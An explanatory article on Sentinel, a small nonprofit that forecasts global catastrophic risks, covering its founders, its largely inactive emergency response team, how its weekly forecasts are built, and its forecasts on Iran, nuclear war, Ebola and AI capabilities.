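# Rai Sur and Sentinel: forecasting global catastrophic risks, including AI

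## Why Sentinel was founded and what became of its emergency response team

Sentinel is a small American nonprofit that watches the news for early signs of global catastrophes. A handful of part-time forecasters go through the week's events, estimate the chance that each will become much worse, and publish their estimates in a free newsletter. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, and Rai Sur, a software engineer, run the organisation. They designed it to have a foresight team that would see disasters coming and an emergency response team that would act on the warnings. The foresight team has worked steadily since 2024, but the emergency response team hardly got started.

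A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill or ruin people worldwide, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI disaster. Definitions vary. Cremades (2026), introducing a survey of such risks in the journal *One Earth*, sets the threshold at roughly the death of a quarter of humanity, or severe disruption of the systems everyone depends on, such as food and energy. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Sentinel's founders write about both, but much of what its forecasters follow from week to week falls well below either threshold. These threats could escalate, but in most weeks none does. In late 2024 the forecasters' watch list included bird flu, solar flares, militant groups in the Middle East and South Asia, AI incidents, Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats and signs of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

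The founders had different professional backgrounds, according to *Sentinel* (Sur and Sempere, 2025), a fundraising post. Sempere co-founded Samotsvety, a forecasting group that had won a major contest by a wide margin, and has consulted for large AI companies. Sentinel drew its first forecasters from Samotsvety. Several of these forecasters are superforecasters, people whose predictions have been among the most accurate in forecasting contests. Sur co-founded Alongside, a cryptocurrency startup that raised over $13 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and served as its chief technology officer. Before that, he worked at Microsoft on software that spread the training and testing of AI models across clusters of computers.

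### From ALERT to Sentinel

The plan for a response team predates Sentinel. In *Case for emergency response teams*, Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit (2022) drew on their own rushed efforts to do useful research during the COVID-19 pandemic, which they thought would have gone much better if the team had trained together beforehand. They proposed a standing reserve called ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team ("longtermist" refers to the view that the far future matters greatly to what people should do now). It would have 30 to 50 reservists, each more than 90% likely to be able to drop other work at two days' notice. A dormant legal entity would hold funds, the reservists would train together for one to two weeks a year, and someone would monitor world events and decide when to call them up. By October 2022 Leech reported that ALERT had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists,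 but the project later lapsed.

Sempere took up the idea late in 2023. He pitched it on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects in public, under the title *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*. He wrote that several people had tried to carry the idea forward and had each given up. He thought it already had plenty of theory behind it but lacked execution. Joel Becker, an early donor, offered $5,000 but was "seriously concerned" that the project would end up raising alarms that nobody responded to.

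It is hard to give Sentinel a single founding date. Sempere's project received its first $10,000 through Manifund in March 2024, enough for an initial forecasting team and about five reservists. A private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, added $85,000 in July. Sur joined that year and appears on a staff list of August 13, 2024 as co-founder and Head of Emergency Response, alongside Sempere as co-founder and Head of Foresight. That autumn the two asked donors for between $346,000 and $852,000 a year to work full time and incorporate as a nonprofit. A year later they were spending about $300,000 a year.

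### The case for watching the near term

In *Sentinel Funding Memo*, Sempere and Sur (2024) assume readers agree that humanity faces serious danger in the coming years and decades. Their argument begins with "black swans", rare events with outsized effects that people struggle to imagine beforehand. If the worst events are of this kind, plans drawn up years ahead will often prepare for the wrong disaster. They apply the same point to AI safety research such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Such work relies on assumptions about how the danger will arrive, and it may take years for events to correct them. In the earlier ALERT pitch, Sempere wrote that he liked the project because he could commit to it without trusting any particular theory of AI risk. He called it "a bet on variance", meaning that the more surprising the future, the better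 the investment.

They also claim that judgmental forecasting, in which people weigh evidence and state a probability without relying on a formal model, works well over months and much less well over decades. Sentinel would therefore use it only for short-range forecasts.

It is less certain that forecasters' skill extends to catastrophes. They earn their reputations on questions that somebody has thought to ask, usually about fairly familiar kinds of event, and a black swan is by definition an unfamiliar event that nobody has thought to ask about. The founders in effect answer that the relevant details appear as a crisis approaches, and that a team already watching can revise its view then. This seems right for a pandemic, which spreads for weeks before most governments react, but is less clear for a nuclear exchange or an AI system that fails suddenly.

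Sempere and Sur next say in the memo that governments and other large institutions respond slowly. Even when a crisis shifts the range of policies that people will discuss, they argue, the shift comes too late. The *One Earth* survey that Cremades describes offers some outside support, since the experts behind it ranked weak state capacity second among fifteen emerging or neglected contributors to catastrophe, after the integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems.

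If institutions are slow, small groups may do better by acting without permission. The founders' main example is VaccinateCA, a group of volunteers, mostly from the technology industry, that formed during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. Californians had no reliable way to find doses. The volunteers called pharmacies, scraped county health departments' social media posts, and within days had a better list than the state. They went on to cover the whole country and work with Google, on a fraction of the budget of California's system. The founders credit the volunteers with saving thousands of lives. In the 2025 post, they note that although everyone knew how valuable the doses were, clinics had been throwing them away at the end of the day because it was nobody's job to tell people where to find them.

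VaccinateCA is good evidence that a small group can outdo a state, but much weaker evidence for pairing responders with forecasters. The volunteers needed no early warning, since the pandemic was already a year old, and the gap they filled needed only phone calls. Phone calls may not help in other catastrophes. Asked about nuclear war in 2022, Leech wrote that conflict between great powers is "unusually hard to influence from the outside" with research and data alone. Authorities can also stop a small group, as another of the founders' examples shows. Winfried Stöcker, a German doctor, developed a COVID-19 vaccine in a private laboratory and was giving it to the public until the police stopped the vaccinations. Sempere and Sur think the authorities were probably wrong, though they allow that the vaccine may have been inferior.

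### How the founders set Sentinel apart

In the 2025 post, the founders compare Sentinel with better-known organisations. They were raising money at the time, which gave them a reason to stress the differences. Epoch, a research group, and METR, which tests what AI models can do, follow trend lines and benchmarks. Sur and Sempere call that work immensely valuable in some futures and "too brittle" in many others. Sentinel instead looks for particular threats as they emerge, such as Reddit posts about chatbot users who develop psychosis, or new uses of autonomous drones. The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting methods and polls experts, and its papers take months or years to appear. The founders see this as a bet on academic standing whose drawbacks could be too great when events move fast. They also think, more tentatively, that Sentinel may choose its forecasters better.

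Sur and Sempere disagree most sharply with the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate programming and then, during 2027, build machines far more capable than any person. They argue that this kind of reasoning has a poor track record when it depends on many conditions. A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, has about an 11% chance of coming true. Something outside the model is then likely to change the outcome. They suggest that public anger over data centres' use of water could slow AI down, as public fear stopped nuclear power in Germany, or that AI might matter sooner through drones than through language models.

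The scenario's predictions for its first year were more accurate than this suggests. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its 2025 forecasts with what happened. On measurable quantities, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the descriptive predictions were on track. The best score on a standard programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast $18 billion. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, rather than the predicted three to nine. The project has since raised its estimate of the overall pace to roughly 70–90% of that predicted, but it conceded that the Chinese state had not consolidated the country's AI projects in mid-2026, as the scenario had described.

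This counts somewhat against Sentinel's founders, but the AI Futures Project graded its own work, and the graders admit that at least one of the successes described something already true when the scenario came out. More importantly, 2025 was the easy part to predict. Sur and Sempere have most reason to doubt the later steps, which depend on more conditions. But their objection misses one use of the scenario. The AI Futures Project's forecasters write down a concrete path, measure how closely events follow it, and adjust their dates accordingly. A scenario can be wrong in many places and still be useful for this. It can't warn of a danger that nobody wrote into it, which is a reason to have someone read the news as well.

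### The response team on paper

By August 2024 Sentinel listed ten people on its emergency response team. They were the two founders, the biosecurity consultant Alex Demarsh, who acted mainly as an adviser, and seven reservists. Leech was a reservist, as was Nathan Young, who had worked on a handbook of technology projects to fight the coronavirus. Sentinel wanted people who could switch to a new task at once, which favoured those without ordinary jobs. Its recruitment page, *Emergency response team*, suggested the phrase "capable strays" for them.

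Once the forecasters judged a risk high enough, they would alert the reservists. If another organisation had the expertise, the reservists would try to get it to act sooner by finding the people able to act and making the case to them. If no such organisation existed, or none was willing, the reservists would do the work themselves until someone better took over. In quiet periods, they were to practise on smaller emergencies and work out whom they could contact.

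Sempere and Sur illustrated this with a scenario in which someone deploys AI persuasion at scale for the first time. Machine-written rumours might cause people to evacuate a city needlessly, as a distraction from some other operation. AI companions might push a political line on their users before an election, or a campaign might persuade NATO members that the United States would not defend them. If the forecasters saw early signs, they would call in the reservists. Those with AI expertise would work out whether a program could tell the machine-made messages from human ones and, if so, pay engineers to build it and offer it to the public. If the attackers were still running small tests, the team would try to trace the servers, identify the model in use by comparing the text with the output of well-known models, and infer the eventual target from the language and subject of the messages. Once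 the campaign was under way, volunteers would interview people who had encountered it and look for facts that undid its influence.

The founders admit that any scenario they could write down was, for that reason, not one of the unimaginable events they most feared. The work would also be hard in practice, because tracing servers and sorting real messages from false ones would probably take data that only the large platforms hold, and the smallest version of the 2024 budget gave emergency response $50,000 a year.

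Some early sceptics told the founders to stick to forecasting and leave the response to others. Sempere and Sur conceded that the response team was unproven, but gave several reasons for trying it. A team that works beside the forecasters can start sooner, and even one day matters a lot when the possible loss is enormous. They trusted talented independents more than emergency professionals, who know earthquakes and volcanoes but may be too sceptical of speculative threats, and more than states, which they considered slow and bureaucratic. The forecasters could also tell them which risks were growing, so that they could recruit people with the right skills in time. These are reasons to want such a team, and the first is strong, but they don't show whether part-time volunteers with little shared training could do the work. Leech and Kulveit had identified relying on such volunteers as the weakness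 of their own effort during the pandemic.

The reservists had a trial run in 2024, when Iran attacked Israel. In a progress update that year, Sempere wrote that he felt much better about Sentinel's ability to detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks ahead than about its ability "to do anything about it".

Donors were divided over the response team when Sentinel raised money on Manifund again, for early 2025. One gave mainly because of it, while Jaime Sevilla, who relied on the newsletter for news outside AI, was "more cautious" about the team. On the fundraising page, a commenter whose acquaintances had suggested joining such a team asked to see the operating procedures, saying that a rapid response takes a lot of infrastructure to set up and maintain. Sur replied, "We don't have any operational documents right now." He wrote that the operations were still taking shape, and that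 so far there were the forecasters' published minutes and a Slack workspace the team could use to raise an alert and coordinate.

### What became of it

In 2025 the founders cut back the response work, which their November post attributed to "funding constraints". Sempere (2025) gave a slightly different reason in *Forecasting global disasters*, an application that won $50,000 from the grants programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Sentinel had moved towards forecasting and software because funders wanted to support that work. His account fits the figures better. By November Sentinel had raised about $700,000 of a target of roughly $1.6 million, enough for more than two years at its current rate of spending. It had put some of that money towards leadership, software, forecasting and publicity, but none towards emergency response.

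The same post contains a new plan for the response side, with prices:

| Proposal | Cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Alert system | $130,000 for development and the first year | Warnings by text message, phone call, Signal and other channels; a sign-up process that records what each volunteer can do |
| Head of Emergency Response | $150,000 a year | Someone to find partners, agree terms with them in advance, run drills and write plans for different crises |
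| Rapid deployment fund | $100,000 | A reserve that Sentinel could spend within 24 hours on travel, protective equipment, the sequencing of a new pathogen or short-notice contractors |
| Three drills | $45,000 | Practice on small problems, to test communications, the speed of decisions and the call-up of volunteers |

Together these come to $425,000, about a quarter of the whole target. Sur and Sempere had given up on the small hand-picked reserve, which they now considered "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable", and hoped to find volunteers among the newsletter's growing readership instead. They also wanted to hire someone for the post that Sur had nominally held in 2024. The plan answers some of the earlier criticism by including the drills and written procedures that the first team lacked. It also assumes that strangers who fill in a form will turn up in a crisis, which only the drills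 would test.

The founders still thought that much of Sentinel's value depended on what people did with a warning. They had also considered a way to encourage action without reservists. Early in 2020, the blogger Jacob Falkovich had published *Seeing the Smoke*, an essay that the founders thought mattered less for its facts about the virus than for making readers feel it was acceptable to take COVID-19 seriously. If Sentinel had built a reputation by the time of an emergency, it could stake that reputation on a warning in the same way.

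Little seems to have changed since. In mid-2026 Sentinel described its emergency response team as "somewhat inactive" on one of its web pages. The page listed nine members, seven of them from the original ten, and the organisation's listed needs included money and "potentially someone to lead emergency response". Sur and Sempere were still in charge, and Leif Sigrúnsson was listed as one of the five forecasters. On its main website, Sentinel still promised to detect black swans early and deploy the response team against them. In late November 2026 Manifund still listed Sempere as co-founder and Head of Foresight, and the latest gifts to Sentinel on his page there, totalling $2,805, dated from about December 2025.

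## How the weekly forecasts are made, with examples from war and disease

With the response team mostly idle, Sentinel's main work is its newsletter, the Global Risks Weekly Roundup. A handful of forecasters can't read all the world's news, so software goes through it first. In 2024 Sempere and Sur put the volume at around two million news items a week, and Sentinel still tells subscribers that it goes through "millions".

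### From news items to questions

The main program looks for events that could kill more than a million people, and for their precursors. As Sempere explains in *Eye of Sauron*, the program's public description, it collects items from Google News, a global news database called GDELT, a Chinese military news site and Wikipedia's current events page. It also takes in narrower feeds, such as announcements of weapons sales. A language model filters the items, and the program groups related ones into clusters. Someone at Sentinel then reviews what remains, saving some items and dismissing others, sometimes a whole cluster at a time.

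Most of the events Sentinel selects must count as precursors, since very little in an ordinary week could kill a million people by itself. Sentinel (2026) opened its 1 June issue with a Russian drone that hit an apartment building in Romania and injured two people. Presumably it came first because Romania belongs to NATO.

Social media posts need separate tools. Sentinel (2025) made its tool for X public in October, warning that it may work less well once many people know about it. In November 2025, Sur and Sempere estimated that even a shallow reading of one Reddit forum cost about 50 cents. A single pass over the roughly 100,000 forums they wanted to follow would cost $50,000, while Sentinel was spending about $500 a month on such services. They found that they could still pick up useful signals if a cheap language model read everything first and a more expensive one only refined the result.

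Sentinel's filtering could miss the dangers its founders most want to detect. Forecasters never see an item that the model wrongly discards, and a model is probably most likely to make that mistake with a danger unlike any before it.

The forecasters then discuss what is left. In late 2025 the team had five forecasters, who together cost about $85,000 a year. Lisa Murillo, who signs her work "belikewater", focuses on biological and geopolitical risks. Vidur Kapur studied medicine and public health and also forecasts for a hedge fund. Tolga Bilge works on AI policy at the nonprofit ControlAI. The other two are Sempere and an anonymous geopolitics specialist. Sur and Sempere say that about half the team leans left and half right, which they think makes its warnings more credible to readers on the right.

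The team has to turn a worry into a question with a threshold and a deadline so that anyone can check the forecast. In March 2026, when war had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, the forecasters asked whether weekly traffic would return to at least 75% of its pre-war level before May. In April they asked instead about free shipping lasting more than a month, and specified that passage through an Iranian "toll booth" would not count as free.

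A question's deadline can also be poorly chosen. One reader objected to a question about whether the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk would no longer be in effect by the end of 2027. The reader thought that uncertainty would cause the damage long before then, and that the question should cover two months instead. Sentinel largely agreed.

### How to read an entry

A typical entry gives one percentage followed by two more in brackets. Sentinel explained in reply to a reader that the first figure is the geometric mean of the forecasters' estimates, and the bracketed figures are the lowest and highest individual estimates. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. If three forecasters say 1%, 1% and 8%, the geometric mean is 2%, while the ordinary average is 3.3%.

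This method gives low estimates more influence than an average would. In January 2026 the team put the chance that the Iranian regime would fall before March at 8.6% (2% to 49%). The combined figure was close to the bottom of the range, even though at least one forecaster thought the regime's fall was about as likely as not. The range gives only the lowest and highest individual forecasts, so it isn't a confidence interval and doesn't show where the other forecasters stood.

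Issue #16/2026 has a good example of how much one person can matter. Americans elect their president through the Electoral College, where a candidate needs 270 votes and can win them while losing the national popular vote. States that join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the popular vote, once the member states hold 270 between them. Virginia had just joined, which brought the total to 222. Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, gave these estimates:

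| Question | Combined estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Will the compact reach 270 votes by 7 November 2028? | 12.5% | 10% to 20% |
| If it does and the Supreme Court rules on it, will the Court uphold it? | 35% | 10% to 57% |
| If the compact reaches 270 and stands, will there be a US civil war by 2030? | 2% | 0.5% to 7% |
| If it does not, will there be a US civil war by 2030? | 1.6% | 0.45% to 3.5% |

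One forecaster's opinion is enough to explain the whole gap between the last two rows, which seem to show that the team thinks the compact would make civil war about a quarter more likely. Sempere added that one forecaster had jumped from 2.5% to 7%, a factor of 2.8. If five people answered and the other four didn't move, that jump would multiply the combined figure by the fifth root of 2.8, raising it from 1.6% to 1.97%. With four people, it would rise to 2.07%. Both round to the published 2%.

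Multiplying the first two rows gives about a 4% chance that the compact reaches 270 electoral votes and survives a Supreme Court ruling. No one could ever test whether 1.6% or 2% was the better estimate, because the United States will either have a civil war by 2030 or not. An entry like this is most useful as a record of what the forecasters considered and how far they disagreed.

The coloured mark in each issue's title has a much looser meaning. Sentinel once explained that green means the team sees no signals of a global catastrophe in the short term. In early March 2026, when a reader asked why the mark had turned yellow, Sentinel replied that the codes were "a bit undefined" but that it made sense to be more alert that week. Sentinel added that it also mattered whether the trouble stayed in the Middle East.

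Sentinel has mostly used yellow during open war involving Iran. The mark was yellow when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from March 2026. It changed to green on 18 May, the week that Sentinel reported an international health emergency over Ebola. The mark was also green on 23 February 2026, although the forecasters thought an American strike on Iran by the end of March was more likely than not. The strike came within a week, so the probabilities are more useful as a warning than the colour.

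### Three forecasters on regime change in Iran

The newsletter usually gives the forecasters' reasoning in a sentence or two. In Sentinel's *Iranian Regime Change?*, a podcast from late June 2025, Sur had them explain it at length. Israel and the United States had just bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and a ceasefire had begun. Kapur thought the subject mattered to Sentinel because a new regime would probably lower the chance of a nuclear detonation in the Middle East over the next decade. Sur asked Sempere, Kapur and Murillo for the probabilities that the regime would fall by the end of August and by the end of the year, let them argue, then asked again.

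| Forecaster | End of August: before | After | End of 2025: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | 7% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Kapur | 10% | 11% | 15% | 17% |
| Murillo | 50–60% | 45% | 60–70% | 65% |

Sempere started from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. In the previous 25 years, governments had fallen in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and, arguably, Lebanon. From this he estimated a 2% to 4% chance per year that any one country's government would fall, which is consistent with a region of four to eight countries. Recent events raised the chance, but he thought 50% was too high. His own forecast of 25% for the next six months was already more than ten times the base rate.

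Since the Second World War, Iran had had one change of government sponsored from abroad, the coup of 1953, and one from within, the revolution of 1979, so Kapur gave each kind a 1% to 2% chance per year. For the following six months, he kept the chance of a foreign overthrow at 2%, because neither Donald Trump nor Benjamin Netanyahu seemed committed to one, and raised the chance of an internal collapse to 12% or 13%. But there had been no mass protests against the regime, and he said that in a country of 90 million, plenty of people would take the jobs of the dead commanders. If Ayatollah Khamenei, who was 86, died as well, the clerics could choose a successor, as they had after Khomeini.

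Murillo thought that history was a poor guide to that summer. Without an outside shock, she would have given the regime another one to five years. Two-thirds of the mosques had closed, inflation was near 40% and winter power cuts were shutting schools and businesses. Now Israel had killed many of the leaders and bombed the headquarters of the forces that suppress dissent. Khamenei had not appeared in public to claim victory after the ceasefire and was rumoured to be ill. She also doubted that Israel and the United States would go to so much trouble to delay the nuclear programme by months or a few years unless they expected the regime to fall.

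Sur challenged that last inference, saying that a short delay might just mean the bombs had not worked well. Murillo agreed that this was possible. He also asked why the regime's survival so far wasn't evidence that it was more secure than she thought. She answered that the damage to the security forces might not bring down the regime alone but could if Khamenei died too, and that governments that feel secure don't carry out mass arrests.

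Sempere accepted much of her analysis but asked, "Why now?" He thought the analysis fit a collapse three years later equally well. Kapur thought she gave the country's problems too much weight, since a regime can have many problems and still survive. All three put the risk well above the base rate, but they disagreed about how much a few weeks of dramatic news should change a forecast.

None of the three forecasters changed their estimate much. Murillo lowered hers by only about five points, though she called it a "red flag" when one good forecaster is far from the others. If Sentinel had combined the three final year-end figures in its usual way, it would have published 28% (17% to 65%). The three estimates were not independent, because Sempere placed his between the other two. He said at the outset that he was confused because two great forecasters were at opposite extremes.

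The regime was still in power at the end of August and at the end of the year. Sempere and Kapur had each given it more than twice the chance that Murillo did of surviving to the end of the year. Base rates were the better guide in this case, but one result isn't enough to tell who forecasts better.

Some of what she described did happen later. In January 2026 Iranians protested and the regime crushed the protests, and within two months a new American and Israeli attack had killed Khamenei, as the Carnegie Endowment recounted. On 2 March Sentinel's forecasters gave a 45% chance (32% to 70%) that the regime would fall by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later they wrote of only "a small chance" that it would be toppled. Nobody on the podcast had defined regime change, and one of Murillo's scenarios had an insider taking over and keeping parts of the old system. Sentinel's January 2026 newsletters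 made the question clearer by specifying that regime change required the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's main military force, to no longer hold power.

### Forecasts about war

Sentinel sometimes publishes between issues when events move quickly. On 27 March 2025, Sentinel (2025) gave a 36% chance that the United States would bomb Iran's nuclear facilities by the end of April. The forecasters had noticed about six B-2 bombers heading to Diego Garcia, an island base within reach of Iran. The B-2 is one of the few aircraft that can carry the largest American bunker-busting bomb. The forecasters cut the estimate to 15% once negotiations began, and April passed without a strike. B-2s did attack Iran in June, during a war that Israel had begun. When that war started, Sentinel opened a shared document overnight, and more than 30 outside contributors helped write its analysis.

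In early 2026 the forecasters followed the build-up to another attack. Sentinel (2026) put the chance of an American strike before April at 34% on 19 January, 66% a week later as warships moved into the region, and 52% on 2 February, while Trump said talks were going on. On 16 February the newsletter gave 69% for a strike before April and 48% for one before July. Someone had probably swapped the two figures, since any strike before April is also a strike before July, and the July figure therefore can't be lower. On 23 February the estimate for a strike before April was 66%.

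These and several other war forecasts now have clear outcomes:

| Date of forecast | Event | Estimate | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2025 | A 30-day ceasefire in Ukraine within six months | 48% (35% to 70%) | No |
| 24 March 2025 | Famine in any part of Gaza by the end of 2025, on the UN-backed scale | 18% (4% to 50%) | Yes, in August |
| 27 March 2025 | US air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities by the end of April | 36% (25% to 60%) | No, but in June |
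| 2 February 2026 | Khamenei no longer Supreme Leader before April | 31% (17% to 60%) | Yes |
| 23 February 2026 | A US strike on Iran by 8 March | 38% (25% to 51%) | Yes |
| 23 February 2026 | A US strike on Iran by the end of March | 66% (55% to 75%) | Yes |
| 9 March 2026 | Hormuz traffic back to 75% of its pre-war level before May | 61% (50% to 75%) | No |

This selection is too small to measure the team's accuracy, but the forecasters seem to have been better at predicting an attack than at judging how soon a war or a blockade would end. Both the Ukrainian ceasefire and the reopening of Hormuz took longer than their estimates suggested.

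On 20 April 2026 the forecasters tried again with two questions due on 3 November, the day of the American midterm elections. They gave a 20% chance (5% to 40%) that hostilities between the United States and Iran would still be going on. They reasoned that Trump wanted to move on, but that Middle Eastern conflicts that have lasted that long tend to continue. They gave a 55% chance (45% to 64%) that ships would have passed freely through the Strait of Hormuz for more than a month by then. So they thought it fairly likely that the fighting would stop but ships would still not pass freely. Both questions were still open at the start of June, a week after Sentinel reported Trump's claim that a deal to reopen the strait was near.

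Nuclear war is much harder to forecast because there is so little history to go on. In *The Sentinel Podcast*, Sur (2025) asked the team on 7 May 2025 for the chance that India or Pakistan would launch a nuclear weapon within 365 days. Terrorists had killed 27 people in Jammu and Kashmir two weeks earlier, and India had begun to retaliate. Sempere split the question in two. He put the chance of a conflict with at least 1,000 deaths at 15% to 20%, up from 12%, and the chance of nuclear use in such a conflict at 1%. He multiplied these to get about 0.2%, double his earlier figure.

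Kapur used the same method and arrived at 0.5%. He put the chance of a major escalation at a similar 20%, but the chance that such an escalation would lead to nuclear use at 2% to 3%. He had started from one wartime use of nuclear weapons in 80 years, or 1.25%. He lowered this because Japan could not retaliate in 1945, but India and Pakistan both can. He then raised it because Pakistan has short-range nuclear weapons and refuses to rule out using them first, and a general who misread the battle might panic.

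His starting point is weak because one in 80 is a yearly rate for the whole world, while he needed the chance of nuclear use in a war between two nuclear powers. There have been very few such wars, and none led to nuclear use. The year passed without a nuclear launch, but that barely helps in choosing between 0.2% and 0.5%.

### Forecasts about disease

In the summer of 2024, as mpox reached four more African countries, Sentinel asked on its homepage whether the World Health Organization would declare the outbreak an international emergency within a year. The WHO did so that August. The forecasters then asked whether at least ten countries outside Africa would record a case by the end of the year, and whether there would be more than 200 such cases. Their first question was useful and early, but not especially obscure, since the WHO had already declared an mpox emergency in 2022. Sentinel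 rated the overall risk as low throughout.

Bird flu was the larger worry that winter. An issue that Sempere shared in late December 2024 led with mutations in virus samples from the first severe American case, in Louisiana. The mutations might help the virus infect the upper airway and spread more easily, but the team added that they would have been more alarming in animals or early in an infection. Sentinel, whose own newsletter had 552 subscribers in November 2024, also contributed to *H5N1: Much More Than You Wanted To Know*, an analysis by the widely read blogger Scott Alexander.

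The 2026 Ebola outbreak was a harder test. On 18 May, after the WHO had declared an emergency over cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the forecasters' middle estimate for recorded deaths by 13 June was 208 (185 to 230). The narrow range showed only that the forecasters had similar middle estimates, not that they were confident in the figure. A week later, the number of suspected deaths had already passed 200.

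The forecasters sharply changed their view of the outbreak. On 25 May, their 90% interval was 870 to 18,000 suspected deaths by the end of June and 3,500 to 200,000 by the end of the year. By 1 June there were between 220 and 300 suspected deaths and the rise had slowed, so the toll would have had to triple or quadruple within a month to reach the bottom of the June interval. The forecasters still gave a 55% chance (35% to 70%) that the outbreak would pass 20,000 confirmed and suspected cases by the end of 2026.

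## What Sentinel has forecast about AI

Sentinel describes its subject as large-scale catastrophes, "particularly those of a speculative nature", and almost every issue of its newsletter has an AI section. Most of the AI forecasts are about smaller, nearer-term matters, such as a test score, a Senate bill or whether a company will survive. The probabilities come from Sentinel's five forecasters, who do not include Sur.

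### What AI will be able to do

METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On 9 February 2026 the forecasters gave a 7.6% chance (3% to 20%) that METR would find a horizon of at least 100 hours for a model by the end of 2026. Sempere (2026) wrote that this might happen if horizons grew faster once models could manage a full day's work, or if developers learned to build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The forecasters disagreed about how much a long horizon would matter outside the test.

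Less than two weeks later, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, its highest figure so far. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would grow from 14.5 hours in late February to 100 hours in about ten months, just before the forecasters' deadline. So the forecasters' 7.6% looked low by the end of February. But the best public models had reached only 27 hours by November, which would put 100 hours about seven months away at the same pace. The two figures are hard to compare, because METR had moved to new and harder tasks and had called the February estimate extremely noisy. Still, the forecasters will probably prove right that 2026 was too soon.

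Sentinel's forecasters seem to have been too cautious about mathematics. They gave a 67% chance (55% to 85%) that by the end of 2026 AI would solve at least one problem graded a "solid result" in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection that Epoch AI grades by how much a solution would matter. In March GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved a problem in the collection that Epoch had graded "moderately interesting". In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The one-in-three chance of failure that the forecast implied now looks high, although the Navier–Stokes solution doesn't settle a question about Epoch's list.

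In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave access only to large technology and security firms. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws in browsers and operating systems. Sentinel's forecasters estimated when a model that anybody can download and run would be as capable. Their average estimate was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028. If they were right, defenders had about eight months to fix the flaws Mythos could find before attackers could download a similar model.

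Sempere didn't specify a test for "Mythos-level" ability, so the forecast may never have a clear result. In early December the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). An open model might therefore match Mythos in general ability but still be worse at hacking, the skill that had alarmed the banks.

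The forecasters doubted that Chinese models would catch up with the best American ones in 2026. On 16 February they gave a 12% chance (10% to 18%) that by the end of the year a Chinese model would enter the top three of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The Chinese startup Zhipu had just released GLM-5, trained entirely on Huawei chips. A week later the newsletter passed on the observation that Chinese developers tend to announce the test results on which they come closest to Western models, and that their models do worse on tests that appear after release.

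### The superintelligence date

On 6 April 2026 the forecasters estimated when someone would build artificial superintelligence, which they defined as an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. They were asked to assume that no government or company slowed AI down and that no catastrophe interrupted its development. The newsletter gave a combined range of 2028 to 2050 and a "median of medians" of 2039, which Sentinel corrected to 2031 a week later. Each forecaster had named the year by which they gave superintelligence a 50% chance of being built, and the "median of medians" is the middle one of those years.

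The correction cut the expected wait from thirteen years to five. The forecasters disagreed widely, with 10th percentiles as early as 2027 and 90th percentiles as late as "never".

The question followed news that Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had moved their own dates earlier because time horizons were growing faster and coding agents were better than they had expected. Sentinel's founders had criticised that scenario for depending on too many steps, though a single date also depends on many steps that are left unstated.

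It is also an odd forecast for a team whose founders meant it to keep to short-range questions. One can defend it as background, because a forecaster who expects superintelligence around 2031 will read a leaked model or a new chip rule differently from one who expects it in 2050, and it helps readers to know which view the forecaster holds. It is weak as a forecast, partly because of its conditions. If a war, a treaty or a disaster delays AI, no one will be able to say whether 2031 was right, and Sentinel was set up to watch for those events. The question about a 100-hour time horizon suits the team better, because its deadline was less than eleven months away and an outside organisation could settle it.

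### Cyberattacks and runaway agents

The announcement of Mythos led British and German authorities to examine the risk to banks. On 20 April, the forecasters published three estimates about cyberattacks over the following year. Two of these were a 14% chance (5% to 25%) that an attack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027, and a 1.6% chance that one would cause the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, to close at least 27% below its earlier level within ten trading days.

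For the first estimate, they pointed to Klez, Sobig and Mydoom, three computer worms that spread by email in the early 2000s and reached $15 billion. Three such attacks in about 25 years is a rate of 12% a year, so 14% is only slightly above the base rate. None of the three is recent, however. The forecasters may have thought that better security had since lowered the risk and that AI was raising it again, but Sempere didn't explain the reasoning.

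The third estimate is confusing as printed. The forecasters' combined 95th percentile for the damage was "$78B ($10B to $300B), with a median of $100B", but a forecast's median can't be higher than its 95th percentile. The $100 billion is probably the median of the forecasters' individual answers, and the $78 billion their geometric mean, with each answer being a sum that the forecaster thought the damage had only a 5% chance of exceeding. Sentinel reported oil forecasts in a similar way in a March issue, where the forecasters' median estimates of the peak price averaged $144 a barrel, "while the median of the medians is $140".

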